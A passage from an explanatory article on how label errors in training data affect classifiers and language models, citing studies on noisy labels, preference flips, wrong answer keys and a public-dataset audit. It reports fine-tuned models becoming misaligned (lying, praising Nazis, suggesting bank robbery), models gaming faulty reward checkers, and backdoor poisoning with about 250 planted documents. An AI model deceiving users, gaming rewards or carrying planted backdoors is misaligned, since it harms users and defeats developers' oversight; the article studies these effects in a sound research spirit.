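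A simpler method illustrates the size of this effect. A program that copies the label of the most similar past ticket will get about 20% of new Spanish tickets wrong. If it instead takes a majority vote among the five most similar, it will be wrong about 6% of the time, which is the chance that at least three of the five are mislabelled. Both figures assume that the bad labels are scattered evenly among the Spanish tickets. Neural networks work somewhat differently, but they also need enough correct examples of a kind to outweigh the wrong ones. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that under diagonal dominance the perfect classifier also agrees best with the faulty labels, but warns that this does not guarantee good results from a limited sample.

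### Diluting correct labels with random ones

A second experiment seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added more and more randomly labelled ones, and tested the trained networks on correctly labelled images. The table gives their most extreme results. Its second column includes random labels that happen to be correct.

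| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Share of labels that are right | Accuracy of best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.7% | 70% (right answer among top five) |

These results fit the matrix. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a picture of a seven has the label "7" 10.9% of the time and each other digit 9.9% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common, by only one percentage point. Networks learn from batches of examples, adjusting their parameters after each batch. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that within a batch the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. In line with this, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of errors.

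The small lead is useful only if there are many correct examples. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50. Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct labels did more harm than gaining random ones. This limits how far a buyer can apply their results, because they added bad labels to a complete set of good ones, whereas a vendor's mistake usually replaces a correct label. If the fifth vendor labels all the Spanish tickets, the classifier has no correct Spanish labels to learn from, and buying another 3,000 from the same vendor won't help.

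Rolnick and colleagues then tried errors that favoured particular wrong classes, using 20 noisy labels for each correct one on MNIST. With evenly spread errors, the correct label would appear 14.3% of the time and each wrong one 9.5%. They gradually increased the frequency of the most common wrong label until it matched that of the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread errors until the two frequencies were almost equal. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong digit was one that networks easily confuse with the correct one.

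This experiment is less reassuring about systematic errors than it seems, because the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one but never more frequent, and the errors depended only on the digit's class, not on the image. Neither restriction holds in the ticket example. Errors that depend only on class can also be harmful when they replace correct labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that such errors in 20% of labels can lower test accuracy by up to about 20%, although robust models tolerate evenly spread errors.

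Irrelevant material did less harm than mislabelled examples of the real categories. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled photographs from a different collection to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static barely affected it. If the same is true of text, the gibberish that some Scale AI contractors reportedly submitted may have done less damage than their plausible but false answers.

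### Errors concentrated in a small group

More recent work directly studies label errors that depend on an example's content. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared two ways of generating wrong labels, running each ten times. Errors drawn at a uniform rate fell on different examples in each run, while a language model's errors kept falling on the same ones. If human annotators behave similarly, collecting more labels for a hard example will not average the errors away. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates such errors by degrading the examples, for instance by blurring or partly covering them, so that researchers know what caused each uncertain label.

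*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ticket example. It uses Waterbirds, a collection of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. A model that looks only at the background can do well on average, but it will fail on the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Ordinary training on the original labels gives 97.3% accuracy on average and 62.6% on the worst group.

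Jo and colleagues tested methods including KNN-RAD, which corrects suspicious labels by comparing them with those of similar examples, then retrains the network's last layer. When they flipped 30% of all labels, spread evenly, KNN-RAD's accuracy on the worst-performing group was 68.9%. When they flipped labels only in the two minority groups, that accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of those groups' labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped.

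The minority groups make up only 240 of the 4,795 pictures in the standard Waterbirds training set, so flipping 60% of their labels corrupts about 3% of the dataset. This is the same overall error rate as in the worse version of the ticket example, and it did far more damage than a 30% error rate spread evenly. The matrix predicts trouble here because wrong labels outnumber right ones in each minority group once more than half are flipped. The classifier's tendency to rely on the background makes the problem worse, and KNN-RAD itself may too, because a mislabelled picture's neighbours may also have wrong labels. The collapse was milder on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4% to 63.7% over the same range.

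Jo and colleagues' own method still scored 78.3% on the worst group in Waterbirds with 60% of the minority labels flipped. It uses a small set of examples with trusted labels and known groups, and gives more weight to training examples that resemble the trusted ones with the same label. The company with the support tickets could do something similar if it had some correctly labelled Spanish tickets, but it would first have to realise that Spanish was a group worth checking. Jo and colleagues say that handling a trusted set that lacks a whole group is still an open challenge.

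### Pretrained models

Many developers now start with a model pretrained on a large amount of other data instead of training a classifier from scratch, which greatly reduces the harm from scattered errors. Zhu and colleagues used DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, to convert each picture into a list of numbers that describe its contents. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers and the faulty labels, without trying to correct the errors.

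A linear classifier trained on DINOv2's features was 95.71% accurate on correctly labelled test images from CIFAR-10, even when 40.21% of its training labels were wrong. Those labels were the worst set in CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset labelled by real annotators. On the 100-category version, where *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) puts the error rate at about 40%, the classifier scored 83.17%, compared with 73.79% for the best of four specialised methods. The wrong labels could not alter DINOv2's features, and a linear classifier has much less capacity to memorise mislabelled images than a large network. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites similar evidence that methods which adjust few parameters are generally more robust to label errors.

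Zhu and colleagues estimated that a wrong label was the most likely one for at most about 4% of the CIFAR-10N images, which largely explains how a dataset with 40% errors could produce such an accurate model. They also proved a limit that pretraining does not remove. If the most likely label is wrong for a fraction ε of examples and there are *K* classes, any method that learns only from the faulty labels can, in the worst case, expect extra errors on at least (*K* − 1)/*K* × ε of all examples. For the Spanish tickets, with three classes and ε = 3%, the limit is 2% of all tickets, the same as if the company guessed the class of every Spanish ticket at random.

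A classifier trained on a multilingual model's representations will probably learn to treat Spanish as a sign of spam, because a ticket's language is usually easy to recognise from them and the classifier can then fit every label. This worst case is not certain. The model may also represent a Spanish billing ticket much as it represents an English one, so the thousands of correct English labels would pull the classifier towards "billing".

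### Deciding who labels what

For a buyer, knowing which vendor labelled which examples is as important as knowing the error rate. Assigning tickets to vendors at random keeps the fifth vendor's mistakes in the minority and makes them easy to find. The company could calculate how often each vendor labels Spanish tickets as spam, and it would get 0% for four vendors and 100% for the fifth. If a single vendor labels all the Spanish tickets, the company has no other vendor's labels to compare them with.

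A drawback of random assignment is that a vendor with no Spanish speakers will make more mistakes on Spanish data than a specialist. One compromise is to send each slice to several competent vendors. Two are enough to reveal a disagreement, but if one of them is consistently wrong, half the labels are wrong and the model has no majority to learn from. If one of three vendors is consistently wrong, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones two to one.

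*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for assigning labelling work when a buyer can afford only one label per example. The paper applies it to sorting warranty claims, which technicians at a manufacturer label by hand. The method estimates the risk of a wrong label from the technician's past accuracy and the model's uncertainty about the claim, then assigns claims to keep the highest risk as low as possible. In effect, it gives the most uncertain claims to the technicians with the best records.

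Summarising each labeller's past accuracy in one number could backfire with the support tickets. If the fifth vendor is 97% accurate overall and the others are, more realistically, 95% accurate, the method will favour the fifth vendor on the tickets that are hardest for the model, which early in training may well be the Spanish ones. Recording accuracy separately for each language would avoid this.

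### COVID-19 chest X-rays

Medical researchers ran into a related problem in 2020, when they rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of that year and reviewed in detail the 61 that passed their screening. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. The version published in 2021 covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

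Many of the researchers had pooled images from several sources. In 16 of the 61 papers, the images of patients without COVID-19 came from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can separate the two groups by recognising a child's chest, without learning anything about the disease. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still tell which collection an image came from, scoring between 0.92 and 0.9997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

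The children's X-rays resemble the Spanish tickets in that nearly everything from one source has the same label. Unlike the tickets, though, the X-rays were labelled correctly, because the children really did not have COVID-19, so relabelling them would change nothing. The problem was that the images for each label came from a different source, with a different kind of patient. The researchers needed X-rays of adults without COVID-19, preferably from the same hospitals as the COVID-19 patients. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, because several public collections let anyone upload images and did not confirm the diagnoses.

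Ordinary testing did not expose the problem. In 47 of the 61 papers, the researchers tested their model only on images from the same sources as its training data, where recognising children works just as well. Some public datasets also combined older ones under a new name, and their makers did not always realise that one component already contained another. One team claimed to have tested its model on outside data, but that dataset included both of the collections used for training. Even a truly separate test set may not be enough, because the same misleading cues can be present in outside data too, according to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. A list of each dataset's components would have revealed the overlap, and a table of patients' ages by diagnosis would have shown that the comparison was between adults and small children.

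## Experiments with wrong answers in language-model fine-tuning

A classifier trained on wrong labels mostly makes mistakes on examples like the mislabelled ones. Wrong written answers can affect a language model more widely, because an answer also shows the model how to treat the person who asked. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models on one kind of bad answer and found that some of the models then behaved badly on subjects the training data never mentioned. They called this emergent misalignment.

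### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change.

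How often fine-tuned models give misaligned replies depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team got misaligned replies 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley's team also tried a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. This suggests that the model had learned from the apparent intent to harm the user, not just from the flaws in the code. But the explanation is incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues later got misaligned replies from GPT-4.1 trained on the same data when they worded their test prompts like the training prompts.

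### Incorrect advice in eight fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and stood out less. The researchers also generated secure and insecure answers to Betley's coding requests.

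Researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on separate sets of correct and wrong answers, then gave them 44 test prompts. A grading model counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every copy trained on wrong answers gave misaligned replies, while the copies trained on correct answers gave none. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

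Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. That may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent. However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar result for dishonesty. In four models fine-tuned on errors in mathematics, code and medicine, subtle errors were often as damaging as severe ones, and sometimes more so.

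Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers, or 1,500, were wrong. With code, it appeared only at 75%, or 4,500, and was mild. At 5%, or 300 answers, both scores were zero. Ten of the 44 test prompts concerned health, which may partly explain the lower threshold for health advice. The researchers warn that 25% is not a safe limit, since deliberate poisoning can work with far smaller shares.

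### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened those whose activity had risen most.

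The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad health advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such characters, including their other bad behaviour.

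The feature's activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the code or health answers were wrong, although the test prompts still detected no problem. A developer with access to a model's internals could therefore use the feature as an early warning for this type of data.

Correct data quickly reversed most of the effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. This is 140 examples in total, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned, but the model repaired this way still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who found a faulty batch and added correct answers on other subjects might therefore restore the model's general behaviour without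 correcting the original mistake.

### Ordinary human mistakes

All these wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also tried flawed data written by people, with good human data for comparison. The flawed data comprised three sets: 6,000 functions with security flaws from public software, 5,039 poor solutions to mathematics problems, and 1,876 general questions and answers. The general set is less relevant here because they had selected its items for faults such as missing images or policy violations, not for wrong answers.

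Some of the resulting models gave misaligned replies, but those models had also become incoherent. Once the researchers excluded the overly incoherent versions, the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o gave less than 1% misaligned replies after training on any of the datasets. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad, and the toxic persona feature activated fairly weakly. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the human datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Both problems therefore most likely arose because the text was unlike what the model would write itself, rather than because it contained mistakes.

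This is the most direct evidence on whether honest errors cause emergent misalignment, and it suggests that they usually don't. It doesn't show that such errors are harmless, because the test measured only malice. A model trained on 5,000 poor mathematics solutions could pass it easily and still have become worse at mathematics.

A vendor's errors also tend to differ from the synthetic ones. Most batches contain a minority of wrong answers, of several kinds, and few of them would endanger anyone. A mistake such as writing that Spain has won three European championships does not suggest that the annotator is malicious.

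A medical project whose guidelines contain a wrong dose is a harder case. Every annotator might repeat the error in careful, confident prose, and the resulting data could look much like the subtly wrong health advice. The model is trained only on the text, so the annotators' good intentions would not protect it. But even in OpenAI's most sensitive mixture, such answers would have to make up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data before the model misbehaved on general prompts. At lower shares, the main danger is that the model repeats the wrong dose.

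### Attempts to replicate the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

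Both of the consistently affected open models have more than 200 billion parameters, but size does not fully explain the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another team's finding that fine-tuning on insecure code did not affect Qwen3-32B, but that about 42% of its replies were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data. This fits OpenAI's finding that bad advice does more harm than bad code.

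In the open models, misalignment also appeared late in training. Stopping early avoided it in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But the task was writing insecure code, so a developer who stops early when training on a vendor's wrong answers still gets a model that has learned most of them.

More recent work questions how well anyone can measure the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but mainly because of a difference in reply length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A similar artefact may partly explain OpenAI's 35-step repair, though nobody has shown that it does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*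 (2026) found that deception rose fairly consistently across models, but every model also became less coherent and some became less capable. It used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

### Wrong answers diluted with good ones

A developer would normally mix a vendor's batch with other data. To test whether this prevents misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned replies to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of replies were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the examples, and some were still misaligned when it made up 5%. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good conversations afterwards didn't fully remove the misalignment either.

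In another of their datasets, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a version with 20% fish recipes answered all the standard questions acceptably. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned.

In both the fish recipes and the Spanish support tickets from the previous section, every example in one slice is wrong and the rest are fine. The poison was deliberate, so the fishing-trip result may not carry over to honest mistakes. But if one vendor wrote all the answers on a subject, honest mistakes can probably also cause a fault that appears only when users ask about that subject, and general test questions can miss it.

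### Flipped preference labels

A preference label contains less information than a written answer, and the simplest error is to name the wrong reply as better. Many developers train on such labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model without building a separate reward model. For each pair, it tries to reduce

*L* = −log σ(*h*), where *h* = β [log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂))]

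Here *y*₁ is the reply labelled better and *y*₂ is the other. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give a reply, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises *h* by making *y*₁ more likely relative to *y*₂. A flipped label swaps the two replies, so *h* becomes −*h* and training pushes the model in the opposite direction.

If careful annotators would prefer reply A with probability *p*, and a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the labels favour A with probability

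*q* = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

This is the transition matrix for two classes. With *p* = 0.9, *q* is 0.74 when 20% of labels are flipped and 0.58 when 40% are, so A is still more likely than the alternative, but by a much smaller margin.

Experiments show the same gradual weakening. In one comparison in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), judges preferred the DPO-trained model's replies to the starting model's replies 85.4% of the time with no added label flips, 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. A result of 50% would mean that training had not improved the replies. Dr. DPO, a variant that gives less weight to pairs the model fits poorly, scored 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6% respectively.

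A developer that knows the flip rate, ε, can correct for random errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss with [(1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′]/(1 − 2ε), where *L* is the loss for the given label and *L*′ is the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels. But the method assumes the same ε for every pair, and, as with the support tickets, a low average error rate can hide a group with a high one. If annotators always prefer the outdated answer on recent events, which make up 3% of a batch, then ε is 1 for those pairs, and a correction based on 3% would barely help. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips that depend on the content of each pair. Ordinary DPO deteriorated rapidly, and methods designed for noisy labels were only moderately robust.

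The original datasets in these experiments also contain errors. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) states that its 0% condition is the original data with no deliberate flips. *RLTHF* (2025) examined the existing errors by reversing every human label that a model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in a dataset of conversations and 20% in a dataset of summaries, and DPO then gave better results on both. The reversals therefore probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, but nobody has established how many of the reversed labels were really wrong.

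### Wrong answer keys

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each question several times, and a program compares each attempt with an answer key or runs it through tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. A common method, GRPO, then scores each attempt *i* against the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

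Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose the right answer is 12, and in eight attempts the model answers 12 five times and makes a common mistake three times, answering 14. If the answer key wrongly lists 14, the mistaken attempts score about +1.29 and the correct ones about −0.77. If the key lists 500 and no attempt matches it, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Wrong keys are therefore most misleading when they match mistakes the model already makes.

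In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys containing its own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all were. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones because it was already inclined to give those answers. Vendors could produce similar keys by accident if their annotators paste in answers from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the model being trained.

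Random keys did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. A possible reason is that if only one of 16 attempts happens to match a random key, it scores about +3.9 under the formula, so training strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs ordinary questions with database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) were wrong. One researcher corrected each error and a second checked the correction. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. A training method designed for noisy answer keys didn't reliably help.

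This is the closest published test of how ordinary annotation errors affect fine-tuning, because people made the mistakes naturally and the researchers trained on the same questions before and after correction. But few buyers would accept a batch in which 62% of the answers were wrong, so the test doesn't closely match a typical vendor delivery, and its result can't show what a 2% error rate would do.

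### Results that found little harm

Other experiments found much less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomly corrupted the test results used to train Qwen3 8B on programming. Scores stayed within one percentage point of those from clean training at error rates of 5% to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depended on what a model already knew. Qwen models tolerated many wrong answer keys in mathematics and science, which had featured heavily in their earlier training. Performance fell for Llama on mathematics, and for Qwen on unfamiliar graph problems, once half the keys were wrong. Llama earned almost the same reward during training at every error rate, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong keys.

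Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and attribute most of the disagreement to different kinds of error. If a checker wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect attempts and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, both at random, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

When both rates equal ε, *J* is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped preferences. As long as *J* is positive, learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so a positive *J* does not guarantee successful training. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is risky to generalise from them.

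In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on answer keys they believed to be wrong. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct keys. Random rewards also produced a large gain, but Llama and OLMo models benefited little or got worse.

Zhu and Kang found that many of the supposedly wrong answer keys were right. In a sample of 20, eight were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent form. They rechecked the whole set and removed 16.4% of it. The model learned no more from the rest than from a reward for putting its answer in the required format.

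Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) attributed the reported gains to benchmark contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also objected that some of the reported gains look smaller when compared with a properly prompted version of the original model.

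The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a quirk of GRPO that can strengthen habits from earlier training even when the rewards are uninformative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the questions matter too. With random rewards, models responded very differently to meaningless text when it came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The mechanism is still disputed, but none of these explanations implies that wrong answer keys teach mathematics. A developer who tests a vendor's data on Qwen and an old benchmark could easily mistake a bad batch for a good one.

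### Checkers that reward the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones, because the model's attempts change in response to the rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in one common format, since the models learned to use another format.

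Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about the 50th step, and progress stalled. Another checker accepted any reply that contained the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with that checker, compared with 85.6% with a correct one. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the models learned to write code with an invented result instead of doing the arithmetic.

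The initial error rate was a poor predictor of this, since a rare word can become common once it earns rewards. A vendor's rubric could contain a similar fault, such as a criterion that gives full marks for recommending a doctor, whatever the question. A sample of existing replies might contain few wrong scores, but a model trained on the rubric could soon recommend a doctor to everyone.

Not every systematic fault grows like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these false passes raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. A fault grows only if the model can find the loophole and use it repeatedly.

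### The number or the share of bad examples

OpenAI's mixtures always totalled 6,000 examples, so the number and share of bad examples rose together, and the results cannot show which of the two matters. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the amount of good data independently of the bad data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues studied deliberate attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. About 250 documents were enough at every model size. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents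 are enough to backdoor large language models* gives this as 0.00016% of the dataset. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Anthropic limits its finding about 250 planted documents to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, so it does not show that 250 accidental errors can spoil any model. An attacker can give every planted document the same signal and response, and can choose a signal that appears nowhere else in the data. Adding more good data then does little, because none of it teaches the model a different response to that signal. Accidental errors, by contrast, usually concern questions that other examples answer correctly, and those examples compete with the errors.

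When answers are mislabelled by accident, as with the Spanish tickets, the share of wrong answers within a slice of the data is therefore likely to matter more than their total number or their share of the whole dataset. If the dataset has only 250 answers about a rare medicine and all of them are wrong, another million examples about other subjects won't correct them.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) modelled a case closer to an accident, which they call imperfect curation. A company wants politically balanced training data but unknowingly includes too much from one side. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were hostile answers to questions about one politician. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score after five passes through the data. Across tests of imperfect curation and two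 kinds of attack, larger open models were generally more susceptible than smaller ones, although the Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend.

Even this result doesn't transfer directly to label errors. The researchers had a model write the hostile answers in the style of a partisan broadcaster, so the bias was much more uniform than careless buying would produce. The other 4,900 or more examples were passages from books, which contained little about the politician. The hostile answers were 2% of the dataset but probably close to 100% of the training signal about the politician. Bowen and colleagues did not test how many balanced answers about the politician would offset them.

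## An audit of ten public datasets and the method behind it

AI developers rarely let outsiders check their training data, so the best evidence on how common label errors are comes from public datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten datasets that researchers use to test and compare models, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Some papers, including *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), give the figure as 3.4%.

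One of the datasets, QuickDraw, has 50 million drawings, so nobody could check every label by hand. The researchers used a program to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. The workers saw the dataset's label and the program's alternative, and said whether one, both or neither fitted the example. If fewer than three of the five chose the dataset's label, the researchers counted that label as an error. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

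| Dataset | Contents | Flags checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
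| QuickDraw | sketches | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Some of these confirmed "errors" are only disagreements, since for 552 of the 725 in IMDB, no majority of workers agreed on a label. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, tried the same procedure and found that it attracted workers who spent implausibly little time on each review. With stricter controls, workers confirmed 41% of the IMDB flags and 51% of the Amazon flags, which would lower the error rates to about 2.2% for IMDB and 2.7% for Amazon.

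The audit also missed many errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine about 1,900 ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' five. The experts rejected the labels of 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, the true error rate is probably closer to 20% than to 6%. However, more than half of the faults in unflagged images were pictures that fitted two labels equally well, so the rate depends heavily on whether those count as errors.

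### Effect on model rankings

Correcting the test labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the order almost reversed when the researchers scored the models on only the 1,428 mislabelled images for which most workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large model that came first on the original labels, came 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last place to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic errors that training and test labels share. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set if such images made up about 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

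The choice of images probably exaggerates this reversal. The researchers used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspicious labels, and included an image in the small set only if workers accepted the alternative label those predictions suggested. ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do well on the corrected labels, and ResNet-18, which has a similar architecture, may have benefited too. Chong and colleagues warn that using one model to clean a test set for comparing several can introduce this bias.

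### Confident learning, step by step

The program that flagged the labels uses a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The method needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities. Suppose a buyer wants to check eight photographs, four labelled "truck" and four labelled "van". The arithmetic is the same for larger datasets.

A network can memorise its training labels, so the buyer divides the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the fourth. After four rounds, every photograph has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
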